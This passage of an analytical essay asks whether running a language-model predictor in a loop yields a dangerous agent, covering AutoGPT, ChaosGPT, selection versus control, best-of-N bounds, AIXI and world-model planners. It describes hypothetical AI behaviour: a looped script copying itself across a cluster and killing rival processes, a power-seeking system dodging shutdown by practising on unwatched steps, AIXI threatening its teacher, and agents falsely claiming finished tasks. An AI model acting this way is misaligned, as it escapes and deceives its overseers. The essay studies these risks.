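The user reads the script and decides not to run it. The rest is Veedrac's account of what could have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed, or placed an irritating number of orders. In the version that ends badly, later calls add the missing feedback until one branch shuts the others down. The original script does not change, so adding anything means writing a new copy of the whole program. Later copies inspect the computer, learn from its command history how to reach the rest of the cluster, and spread there. A commenter asked how one branch could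 shut down the others and was told that all the programs run with the same permissions, so the operating system's ordinary command for stopping a program would work.

The original script performs what the table calls execution, once for each idea. The model writes any code for feedback or selection during the run, so the script is short mainly because it leaves nearly everything to later calls. As posted, the script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so it would prompt the model for code to implement a blank. The mistake is presumably Veedrac's own, but it shows how much the bad ending requires. Some call would have to detect and repair such a mistake with ten seconds of thought and no memory, and other calls would have to do the same for each later mistake.

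One commenter objected that people have to think while they carry out a plan, not just beforehand, and that the one-line difference between an oracle and an agent holds only "in the limit". Veedrac replied that the system in the story produces its actions one at a time, as they are needed. That is true, so the objection applies better to the hypothetical planner than to the script.

Veedrac also argues that the agent part of a system can be crude, since it only has to keep calling the model. An agent that isn't good at anything is no more dangerous than a dog, which also has goals. The danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and on this view the model already had that ability before anyone ran a script.

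### What the number of lines measures

A common reply to people who think the loop turns a predictor into an agent is that, if the added code is short and simple, the whole system's ability must have come from the predictor, and the predictor was nearly an agent already.

The reply is right about knowledge. If the restaurant loop sends a polite message in Thai, the Thai came from the model. But parts can do things together that none of them can do alone. Suppose a program prints every number from 0000 to 9999, and we add a line that tries each number on a four-digit padlock and stops when it opens. The system can now open any such padlock, although nobody would say that the original program could nearly identify the combination. The missing information came from the lock, and the new line used it. Similarly, the fact that the Italian restaurant was full came from its website, not from the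 model or the code.

How widely this point applies depends on the number of options. With a twenty-digit combination and a million tries a second, the same line could need about three million years. Something would first have to narrow down the options, and the added line can't do that. Most ambitious goals are more like the twenty-digit lock, since the number of possible plans is enormous and trying one may take months. For such goals the reply is largely correct, and most of the ability has to come from the predictor. But then the argument depends again on premise 1, which the shortness of the code does not support.

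Small changes in code can also make large changes in behaviour. A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature is below 20 degrees. If someone replaces "below" with "above", it heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones unheated. The number of lines added depends on what other people have already packaged. A program can beat every grandmaster with one added line that calls a chess engine, even if it was nowhere near that strength before.

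Adding the loop takes so few lines of code that a company publishing a predictor can't assume nobody will do it. That is a reason to test the predictor in a loop before publishing it. The line count doesn't show what the loop will produce, and a great many people tried adding one in 2023.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, two small programs that ran such models in a loop had become famous among programmers. The early public version of BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was little more than a hundred lines long. It kept a list of tasks and called the model three times in each round, to carry out the top task, add new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list. AutoGPT, by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, let the model search the web, read and write files, and run code. The user entered a few goals. In each round the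 model wrote its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command. AutoGPT then ran the command and added the result to the record. By default it waited for the user to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that step.

Both programs executed tasks and fed the results back to the model. BabyAGI's reordering was a weak form of search, since it chose among tasks without predicting the results of each. OpenAI had also trained the underlying models with rewards, so neither program tested a pure predictor.

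Neither worked well on open-ended goals. Users reported that the programs repeated searches, split tasks into smaller and smaller ones, drifted from the original goal and claimed to have finished things they hadn't. Every call to the model also cost money. In April 2023, someone ran AutoGPT in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT, with destroying humanity among its goals. It searched for the most powerful nuclear weapon, saved some notes about it and posted on Twitter. The loop directed the model's outputs at the goal but brought the program no closer to achieving it. ChaosGPT is a decent example of goal-directed behaviour in a very thin sense, but it counts against the nearness claim for these models.

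Ngo had described much the same failure in the 2021 conversation. He imagined a system trained on experiments lasting hours or days. When run for a week or a month, it "forgets what it's doing", as GPT-3 did in long texts, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky doubted that the limit would last. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, had gone on to handle about 4,000, and said another factor of ten wouldn't surprise him. Ngo's description fits the agents of 2023, but Yudkowsky was right not to rely on the limit, since later agents stay on task much longer.

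### Loops around coding agents

In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison defined a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop" to reach a goal (Willison, 2025). This definition covers execution and feedback but does not require search. His examples are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which run the code they write, read the error messages and try again. He calls them brute-force tools and says they can often reach a solution if a person reduces the problem to a clear goal and provides tools for working towards it.

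That condition matters for premise 4. In a coding agent, the tests do the job of the padlock, and somebody has to choose or write them. Willison considers designing such loops a critical new skill, which suggests that it involves more than writing a few obvious lines. The code around a model, including its tools, prompts and checks, is called a scaffold or harness, and the loop itself is usually a very small part of it.

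Programmers have since put further loops around these agents. In 2025 Geoffrey Huntley described one that he called Ralph, after a character in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form it is a single line of shell code that runs a coding agent repeatedly with the same prompt, restarting it each time it finishes. Each run begins with no memory of the previous one but gets feedback through the files that run left behind. This loop can turn a short session into one that lasts all night. But it restarts a complete agent that already contains a reward-trained model, so its effect is little evidence of what the same line would do for a base model.

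*the coming loop*, a programmer's essay from June 2026, complains that in long unattended runs, models add fallbacks where they should make errors impossible, duplicate code and cover unclear designs with more machinery. The programmer finds the results worse than the previous autumn's, because the agent now works for thirty minutes or more without interruption, whereas a person used to step in much more often. This is one programmer's judgement, but it differs from the complaints of 2023, which were that agents got stuck. One possible explanation is that a loop improves what its checks measure, and tests don't measure whether a design is clear. The person who used to step in also judged the design, and nobody has a line of code that can replace that judgement.

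## Selection and control as two kinds of optimization

Premise 2 is about the restaurant loop choosing among three options, and premise 3 is about it changing plans when the Italian restaurant turns out to be full. People call both "optimizing", so they can easily mistake evidence for one premise for evidence for the other. But a program that picks the best of a hundred essays may be useless at recovering from a cancelled booking.

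The names "selection" and "control" come from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). He started from Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, which is based on how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski pointed out that some processes can try many of those possibilities, while others get only one.

### From simulated annealing to chess

His standard example of selection is simulated annealing, which can find, say, a short delivery route through fifty towns. The algorithm builds a route, measures its length, alters it and measures again, and after many rounds it outputs a single route. It could build any possible route. A route's length doesn't depend on which routes the algorithm tried before, and trying a bad route wastes only computing time.

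His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. Its sensors give it some information about how the flight is going, but it gets the full result only at the end, when it is too late to use. Each turn affects both whether it hits the target and which turns are still possible afterwards.

Selection and control also have to be measured differently. We can compare the delivery route with routes drawn at random. To measure how well the missile optimizes, we have to decide what an unguided missile would have done, and perhaps also infer what the missile was aiming at, since a controller needn't store its goal explicitly.

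A thermostat is a controller that compares no options. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any visible search. A chess program combines control and selection. Playing the game is control because the program can't take a move back, but it uses selection to choose each move, evaluating a great many possible moves first. Demski says this is the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. The restaurant loop has the same structure on a tiny scale. People usually picture a dangerous AI as a planner that searches inside a control loop.

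A selection process can also contain a control problem. This happens when each test of an option takes a lot of time or computation, so the search algorithm has to control which options it tests, and it can't undo a wasted test.

### Where the line falls

Demski tried several ways to turn these examples into a definition and found a counterexample to each.

The first proposed difference, perfect feedback, does not separate selection from control. Simulated annealing can measure every route exactly, while the missile gets only imperfect feedback. But many search algorithms, including the one that trains most neural networks, work with noisy or approximate scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

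Another possible distinction between selection and control was whether each choice affects later ones. The missile's turns do this, but the routes tried by the algorithm don't. The bandit problem is a counterexample. In the standard version, choosing a slot machine leaves all the machines unchanged, but Demski still counts the problem as control because the learner must accept the result of every pull.

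This suggested a third criterion, offline or online. In an offline process only the final output matters, while in an online process every result along the way counts. Demski thought this the best of the three, but natural selection doesn't fit it. He considers natural selection an obvious case of selection, although it never stops to deliver a final output and every generation has to survive. (A commenter replied that it may not be a good case of selection in the first place, since it can only modify creatures that already exist, and those creatures are part of one another's environment.)

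Demski suggested that "selection" and "control" may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused. Nobody seems to have settled the matter since. *Defining optimization*, an undated research page, still lists a formal definition as a core problem. For the loop argument, the offline criterion is the most useful because it draws attention to what happens to failed attempts. A loop that drafts sixteen emails and sends the best one discards the other fifteen before anyone sees them, while a loop that sends an email, waits for the reply and tries again has already sent each failed attempt to someone.

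### Returning to a target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it takes a different path but still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer. Builders working from a blueprint also pass this test, since they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls fail it, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap also fails, because it keeps water in but doesn't bring back water that has got out.

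This definition doesn't separate selection from control. The square-root program is a search algorithm and the builders are steering, and both pass. It is also generous, since a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as a weak optimizing system. Flint therefore adds measures of degree. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Retargetability is whether a tiny change gives the system a different target. (A third measure, duality, is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on.)

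The restaurant loop is fairly robust to disturbances outside the computer, such as a full or closed restaurant, but if someone deletes its log, it loses both its goal and its memory. It is extremely easy to retarget. Replacing the first line of the log with "Goal: a plumber before noon" redirects the whole system, whereas making a ball roll to a different place requires reshaping the valley. Flint doesn't count a network that identifies faces in a single pass as an optimizing system, and a single call to a language model seems to fall outside his definition for the same reason. So by that definition, adding a loop can create an optimizing system even if the model inside is unchanged.

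### Searching the map or the territory

John Wentworth drew a related distinction between searching a map and searching the territory. Someone looking for the quickest way to work can compare routes on a street map, or drive a different route every morning and keep the fastest. The procedure is almost the same, but the first search takes place in a model and the second in the world. A map takes effort to make, but people can reuse it for questions they hadn't thought of when they made it. Searching the territory doesn't require a map, so errors in a map can't affect the result.

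This distinction is similar to Demski's, but the two sometimes classify a case differently. The program from the previous section that tries every combination on a padlock searches the territory, because it acts on the real lock. It is still doing selection in Demski's sense, because all the combinations stay available and a wrong one does no harm. If the lock jammed after three wrong tries, the program would face a control problem.

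In the restaurant loop, the scores are the model's forecasts of what will work, so selecting by score is a search of the model's map of the world. The loop interacts with the world itself through the booking form. Premise 2 describes selecting outputs "by their results", which could mean either forecast or actual results. Selecting by forecast results is only as good as the forecasts, while the loop can't select by actual results without first producing them.

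Commenters on Demski's essay disagreed about how the two kinds relate. One treated internal search as a special case of Flint's optimizing systems. Another objected that a search runs on the system's model of the world, so a system with a wrong model may search hard without optimizing anything outside itself. The first replied that the search still pushes the computer's own memory towards a particular state, which satisfies Flint's definition. The second accepted this as redrawing the system's boundary. But he or she then described a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one go, with no sequence of guesses that could be disturbed.

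The objector is right for present purposes, because people fear a looped predictor's effects outside the computer. If a loop scores three restaurants using last year's opening hours and books the best one without checking that the hours are still correct, it has searched properly, but the party of four may arrive to find the restaurant closed.

### Four loops

| Loop | What the code compares | What a failed attempt leaves behind | Kind of optimization |
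|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N answers | N answers to one prompt | Nothing | Selection |
| Retrying until tests pass | Each new program with a pass mark | Nothing, or an error message for the next call | Selection, plus feedback if the message goes into the prompt |
| Agent that acts and observes | Nothing, unless the code adds a scoring step | A changed situation | Control, often with selection inside |
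| Evolving population of programs | The programs in each generation | The better programs, which go into later prompts | Selection over many rounds |

The effects of the second loop depend on its setting, even when the Python is the same. Retrying is harmless if every attempt starts from a clean copy of the code. But if the tests run against a company's live customer records, one bad attempt can delete some of them, and the next attempt starts from a worse position.

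The fourth loop resembles natural selection but avoids part of the commenter's objection, because the programs can all be scored on one fixed test instead of against each other. Unlike best of N, it also carries improvements forward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes between using a fixed procedure to select from a fixed model's outputs, where nothing accumulates, and adaptation that persists in weights or stored text. In the evolving population, the model's weights never change, but later calls receive better programs to start from, so the model draws from a different distribution each time.

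### How far best of N can move a predictor

Best of N is simple enough that its effect on a model's outputs can be measured exactly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of outputs after selection and the model's original distribution. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of one nat means that selection has made these outputs about 2.7 times as probable, as a geometric average.

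Rank all possible answers by score and give each one its percentile u, between 0 and 1. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of N lands below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is then

∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this comes to 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with N, reaching 5.9 nats for a thousand answers and 12.8 for a million.

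Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper limit on the divergence. Many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples the code draws, because selection can at most return the better answer every time. The formula is close to exact when each possible answer is improbable, as with long texts, and N isn't too large. It depends only on how the scorer ranks the answers, so it holds for both base models and reward-trained models.

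As a cruder but more usable limit, selection can multiply the probability of any particular answer by at most N, because the code can only return an answer that the model has produced. If a brilliant plan turns up once in a million samples, best of sixteen returns it at most sixteen times in a million. Beirami and colleagues show that, measured by the scorer used for selection, the best of N can still beat a fresh answer from the same model up to N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 94% for sixteen. Some of those wins may not be real improvements, because, as *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out, an imperfect scorer can give a higher score to an answer that only exploits its errors.

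If a loop retries until an answer passes, and a fraction w of the model's answers pass, it needs 1/w attempts on average and moves the distribution of answers by log(1/w) nats. When one answer in sixteen passes, the loop averages sixteen attempts and moves the distribution by 2.77 nats. This is more than choosing the best of sixteen answers achieves, because the loop continues past sixteen attempts if none has passed.

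### A task with twenty steps

Selection looks rather weak when the code selects only once, at the end of a task, but stronger when it can select at each step.

Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. A complete plan is then right with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. If the model attempts the whole plan four times, the chance that at least one attempt is right is about four in a million.

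If the code instead checks each step before going on to the next, with up to four tries per step, a step fails only if all four tries fail. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, and all twenty succeed with probability (15/16)²⁰, or about 27.5%. Both methods make at most eighty step attempts in total, but the second is about 72,000 times as likely to finish the task. The code would need to try about 337,000 complete plans to have the same chance of success.

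Choosing the best of four complete plans moves the distribution by at most 0.64 nats. Choosing up to four times at each step moves it by about 0.46 nats per step, which adds up to 9.2 nats over twenty steps. Beirami and colleagues report a milder version of this effect in real language models. Picking the best continuation block by block generally gives similar results to picking the best finished answer, with about a tenth as many samples.

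The example assumes that the code can detect errors and undo them. If it can't detect them, it has no way to determine when to try again. Even a check that misses only one in ten wrong steps reduces the chance of success from 27.5% to about 6%. If a wrong step can't be undone, the first mistake ends the run, and the chance of success falls back to one in a million.

Good forecasts can partly replace the ability to undo. If the model proposes four options for a step and the code can tell which would work before carrying any of them out, the success rate for the whole task is again 27.5%, and no failing option is ever carried out. But the forecasts have to be very good. If they raise the success rate per step only from 50% to 80%, the whole task still succeeds only about 1% of the time.

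It is also optimistic to assume that the tries are independent. A model that misinterprets a step may make the same mistake four times in a row, and then both methods fail at that step. Including an error message in the prompt can help, because it changes what the model is likely to generate next.

### Different premises, different failures

Premise 2 holds for selection almost by definition, as long as the predictor's outputs vary somewhat. But the bound limits how far selection can shift those outputs, so for a hard goal the predictor must already produce good plans reasonably often, which is premise 1.

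Selection fails when none of the options is good or when the score is wrong. Drawing more candidates helps with the first problem but can worsen the second, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that scores well. Rejected candidates do no harm if the code only scored them.

Premise 3 can provide far more improvement per attempt, as the twenty steps show, but only if errors are reversible and visible in time, conditions the premise leaves out. A controller fails when it pays a deposit it can't get back, or when it learns of a mistake only after the next three steps have built on it. In Flint's terms, a large enough disturbance pushes the system out of its basin, and nothing brings it back. In the comments on Demski's essay, one of the writers whose essay on optimizers had prompted it suggested that a selector in a very unfamiliar situation will still pick something that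 scores well, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this, but if true, it would make selection more worrying than control when the score is wrong.

Software suits these conditions unusually well, because tests reveal many errors and programmers can restore an earlier version of the code. Most of the goals that worry safety researchers do not suit them. A system that tries to gain power against people's wishes may get few second chances, because someone who notices the first failed step can switch it off. It could practise on unwatched steps, or on copies of the software it means to attack. It would depend on forecasts for the remaining steps, and the example suggests that these would have to be right nearly every time.

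## Systems that maximize over a predictor's forecasts

The argument holds for some systems because of how they are designed. They contain a world model, which predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation, and code that takes the action with the best predicted outcome. The purest example is a theoretical design that has not been built.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. It lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ (a camera image, say) and a number rₖ, its reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

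```
a_k  =  argmax     Σ      …   max     Σ      [r_k + … + r_m]   Σ  2^(−ℓ(q))
         a_k    o_k r_k       a_m  o_m r_m                     q
```

The predictor is the sum at the right-hand end. Each q is a computer program that might be generating everything the agent perceives. The sum includes only programs that output exactly the perceptions o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method of prediction in the 1960s.

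The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards still to come. Each Σ to their left averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each max picks the best action. The Σs and maxes alternate because a later action can depend on what has happened by then.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which normalize to 80% and 20%. If AIXI goes left, the first program outputs a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. If it goes right, the first outputs 0 and the second 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If more cycles remained, a reward of 0 after going left would rule out the 10-bit program.

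No computer can run AIXI. To find the programs that fit, it would have to determine what every program eventually outputs, and no general method can do that. AIXI is only limit-computable, meaning a computer could output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nothing would show when it had settled. The planning is also infeasible in practice. With three actions and ten possible perceptions per cycle, looking ten cycles ahead involves about 590 trillion branches.

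According to Hutter, researchers have proved that AIXI learns the correct predictive model and that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. A variant also earns, in the long run, as much average reward as an agent that was fully informed from the start. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. This is close to true by definition, since AIXI's formula maximizes exactly this quantity.

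It doesn't guarantee good behaviour in any particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a counterexample by Jan Leike and Hutter called the dogmatic prior. The weights depend on the programming language, and some languages give a very high initial weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever. The agent then sticks to the routine and never collects the evidence that would refute the hypothesis.

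If we delete every max from AIXI's formula and supply the actions ourselves, we get a forecaster with no goal. Adding the max operators makes it an optimizer, so AIXI shows that the existence claim holds in principle. Its reward comes from outside, and Hutter lists threatening its teacher to get more reward among the ways such an agent might treat people. But AIXI assumes all of premise 1, because its predictor already takes actions as input and outputs rewards.

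Hutter reports that one of AIXI's computable variants, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal predictor with a method from data compression and searches only a sample of the branches. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### One round of model predictive control

Engineers use a scheme that needs much less computation, called model predictive control. A program forecasts the outcomes of many action sequences, executes only the first action of the best one, observes what happened and starts again. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes an architecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that works this way, with a world model, a module that scores each predicted future, and a planner.

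For example, a greenhouse is at 16 degrees, and its heater can be off, low or high. The model forecasts that these settings will change the temperature by −2, +1 and +4 degrees an hour, respectively. The target is 20 degrees. The program scores each two-hour sequence of settings by adding the forecast temperature's distance from the target after the first hour to its distance after the second, and lower scores are better.

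| First hour | Then off | Then low | Then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (14 degrees) | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Low (17 degrees) | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| High (20 degrees) | 2 | **1** | 4 |

The cheapest sequence is high, then low. The program sets the heater to high for an hour and discards the rest of the plan. During that hour, somebody leaves the door open, so the thermometer shows 18 degrees instead of 20. The program repeats the calculation from 18, and now the cheapest sequence is low, then low.

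The target temperature is set in the cost function, not in the forecasts. If we change it from 20 to 12, the system turns the heater off, even though the model and its forecasts stay the same. The system selects an action in each round, and repeating the rounds lets it control the temperature.

The program compares fixed sequences of actions, while AIXI compares plans with a branch for every possible observation. The program can omit the branches because it plans again after each action. The number of sequences still grows quickly, from nine for two hours to about 3.5 billion for twenty, so most planners test only a sample.

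### A video predictor that moves a robot arm

The greenhouse model consists of three numbers that a person could write down. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner built on a model that learned to forecast mostly from video.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict a compressed description of the hidden parts rather than every pixel. This network could not be used for planning, because its predictions didn't take an agent's possible actions into account. The researchers then froze it and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. Seven numbers described each movement by giving the change in the hand's position, angle and grip. The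 second network learned to predict the description of the next frame from the movement and the frames so far. The clips included failed attempts, and nobody labelled which had succeeded.

A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program samples 800 possible movements, forecasts the result of each and measures how far it is from the photograph. It then draws new samples around the best ones, ten times in all, before executing one movement and taking a new camera image. This takes 16 seconds per movement. Assran and colleagues compared the system with Octo, a robot model that they had trained to imitate the human operators. They ran ten trials per task in each of two labs that did not appear in the training data.

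| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

This is good evidence for the loop argument, because all the training was for prediction. The model never received a reward, and the optimizing comes from a short search around it. (The cup results suggest caution about the exact numbers, since picking up a cup and placing it somewhere succeeded more often than grasping it.)

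The planning was shallow, however, and the timings above are for plans only one movement long. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the code switched between them after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues explain that as plans get longer, forecast errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

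Later work has improved the forecasts and lengthened the plans. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20% improvement in grasping on real robot arms. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tests planners on robot-arm tasks built on the REALM environment, where V-JEPA 2.1 succeeds 35.2% of the time. Replacing only its predictor, and keeping its image descriptions and its measure of distance from the goal, raises this to 58.3%. The full Slot-JEPA system reaches 86.1%. So the predictor can account for much of the difference between a poor agent and a fairly good one.

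*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that sets its own intermediate goals. Its upper levels forecast further ahead in less detail and set targets for the level below. In a simulated maze where a four-legged robot has to walk to a given place, the top level tracks the robot's approximate position but not the pose of its legs. Using three levels instead of one raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and took less computation. The three-level planner did badly at pushing a block into position, probably because the recordings were too short to train the upper levels properly.

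### How maximizing finds the errors in a forecast

Suppose 100 plans are all worth zero. A model forecasts the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and the code picks the plan with the highest forecast. That forecast is about 2.5 on average, even though the plan is worth zero. The average rises with the number of plans, from 1.5 for ten to 3.9 for ten thousand. Decision theorists call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

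Choosing by forecast still helps when the plans differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest forecast among 100 plans is about 3.5, and that plan's true value is about 1.8. The owner gets about half the forecast value, but much more than from a plan picked at random.

Large, rare errors are worse. Suppose a model forecasts 999 plans in every thousand correctly but predicts perfect success for the remaining one, which is a bad plan. A planner that compares ten plans has a 1% chance of including one of these bad plans. With a thousand plans the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. The planner picks such a plan whenever it finds one, so a more thorough search makes a bad choice more likely.

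Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in learned world models. In one test, a simulated agent had to go through a door from one room to another. The planner normally refined its plan 30 times, and the researchers tested the plan after every refinement by executing it. Success rose to 56% after 11 refinements, then fell to 39% after 30. When they let the search run longer, success fell to 28% after 60. Throughout, the model predicted better and better outcomes for the plans. Its forecasts separated failing plans from working ones only about as well as chance.

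They traced this case to a mistake in the training data. In the video frames the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far actions would carry the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Success reached 82% after further training on corrected positions. With the uncorrected data, it reached 76% when a small second network checked whether the planned actions matched the predicted movement.

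The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and the extra check brought no significant gain. Replanning can also correct many of the failures. On the wall task, with each search limited to ten refinements, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan, made after seeing where the first had led, raised this to 88%. Replanning only helps if the agent can still try again after its first mistake.

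Better training reduces the problem but probably can't remove it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner drives the model into situations that were rare or absent in training, where the model's errors are large, and proposes training the model further on the situations the planner produces. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that does better in the real environment. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, although a weaker form of exploitation can be avoided within a limited planning horizon.

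This counts against the idea that searching harder over a predictor's forecasts is enough to make it a stronger agent. In the wall task, the extra search left the agent on the wrong side of the wall. But this is little reassurance about safety, because to an owner who checks only the forecasts, the plan seems to keep getting better.

### Game networks with and without search

In Go, the rules determine exactly which position a move produces, so a program doesn't have to forecast it. Only the evaluation of that position is uncertain, and search improves play greatly. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network rated most promising. A 400-point lead in Elo means odds of ten to one, so a gap of 2,130 points would mean odds of about 200,000 to one, if the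 scale holds for gaps that large.

The network learned from games played to win, predicting the winner and the moves that its own search preferred, so it was not a pure predictor. The comparison still isolates what the search adds, because the weights are the same with and without it. Without search, the network was rated just below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

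A chess program can play strongly without searching at the time of the move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a network of the kind used in language models, trained to predict how Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, evaluates moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that this network plays at grandmaster level without search. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the code plays the move with the highest estimate, so the system still maximizes over forecasts but looks only one move ahead.

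The search had taken place earlier, when Stockfish evaluated the training positions, and the network learned to predict those evaluations. A predictor that has learned from the results of planning can need very little code around it, so danger may not be limited to elaborate loops. It is unclear whether ordinary text contains planning results of comparable quality, since no equivalent of Stockfish exists for tasks such as founding a company.

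### From forecasting text to forecasting consequences

All these systems forecast or calculate the consequences of an action. A language model instead gives the probability of the next piece of text, even when the text is about actions.

Stories in which someone calls an ambulance probably mention a death more often than stories in which nobody does, because people call ambulances in serious cases. A loop that chose the action whose continuation most often ended well would therefore not call one. Assran and colleagues faced a similar problem with video and solved it by training a new network on recorded actions. The problem may be smaller for a language model, since text also contains many explanations of what ambulances do, and a prompt can ask directly what would happen if someone called one. The restaurant loop's question "Chance that this works?" is a prompt of this kind. The answer is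 still a prediction of what somebody would write about the outcome, and premise 1 holds only if it is also a good prediction of the outcome itself.

In 2023 a planner called RAP used LLaMA-33B, a base model, to solve puzzles about stacking blocks. The model proposed moves and, when prompted differently, forecast where the blocks would be afterwards, while a tree search chose among the resulting plans. RAP's success rate was reportedly a third higher than that of GPT-4 reasoning step by step. This supports premise 1 for a pure text predictor, but the evidence comes from a world where a few sentences describe every possible action and its effect.

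*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) applies the idea to a richer setting, in which a language model plays games. The model receives the current state, one candidate action and its own notes on the rules. It reasons in writing, then predicts the next state and the immediate reward in ordinary sentences. It repeats this for each action so the code can choose among the predictions, as in the greenhouse example.

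It is harder to establish whether such forecasts stay accurate over many steps. *From Word to World* (2025) points out that earlier tests mostly measured single steps in a few settings, so it was unknown whether language models could produce long sequences that would work in the real environment. Its approach is to train models further on long records of actions and results, which takes them some way from pure text prediction and resembles the second stage of V-JEPA 2.

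*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) measures how closely its system's predicted observations match the real ones in simulated households and science experiments, and whether agents complete more tasks when they receive the predictions. Both measures are necessary because a model can predict ordinary situations well and still mislead a planner. The flawed world model that sent the agent to the wrong side of the wall had a normal error rate on its validation data.

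## When selecting among outputs adds capability

A planner that chooses plans by their predicted outcomes depends on those predictions being accurate. Many loops avoid this problem because the model writes a finished product, such as a proof or a program, that a verifier checks before anyone uses it. If the model writes a hundred programs and only one works, a good verifier can find it, so the system succeeds at a task the model alone rarely manages. With a bad verifier, the same loop returns wrong answers that look right. So even if selection directs outputs at a goal, which is premise 2, how much capability it adds depends on how good the verifier is.

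### The arithmetic of checking

Coverage is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If the model is right with probability p each time, independently, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, ten samples contain a right answer 9.6% of the time, a hundred samples 63% and five hundred 99.3%. (Many papers call coverage "pass@k".)

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model succeeds one time in ten on half the problems in a set and never solves the others. Its average accuracy is 5%, and if you put that average into the formula, you get 99% coverage with a hundred samples. Real coverage can't exceed 50%.

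Coverage shows only that the samples include a right answer. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If each answer has a p = 1% chance of being right, then out of 10,000 answers it accepts all 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. Running the loop longer adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion, so the figure stays at 17%.

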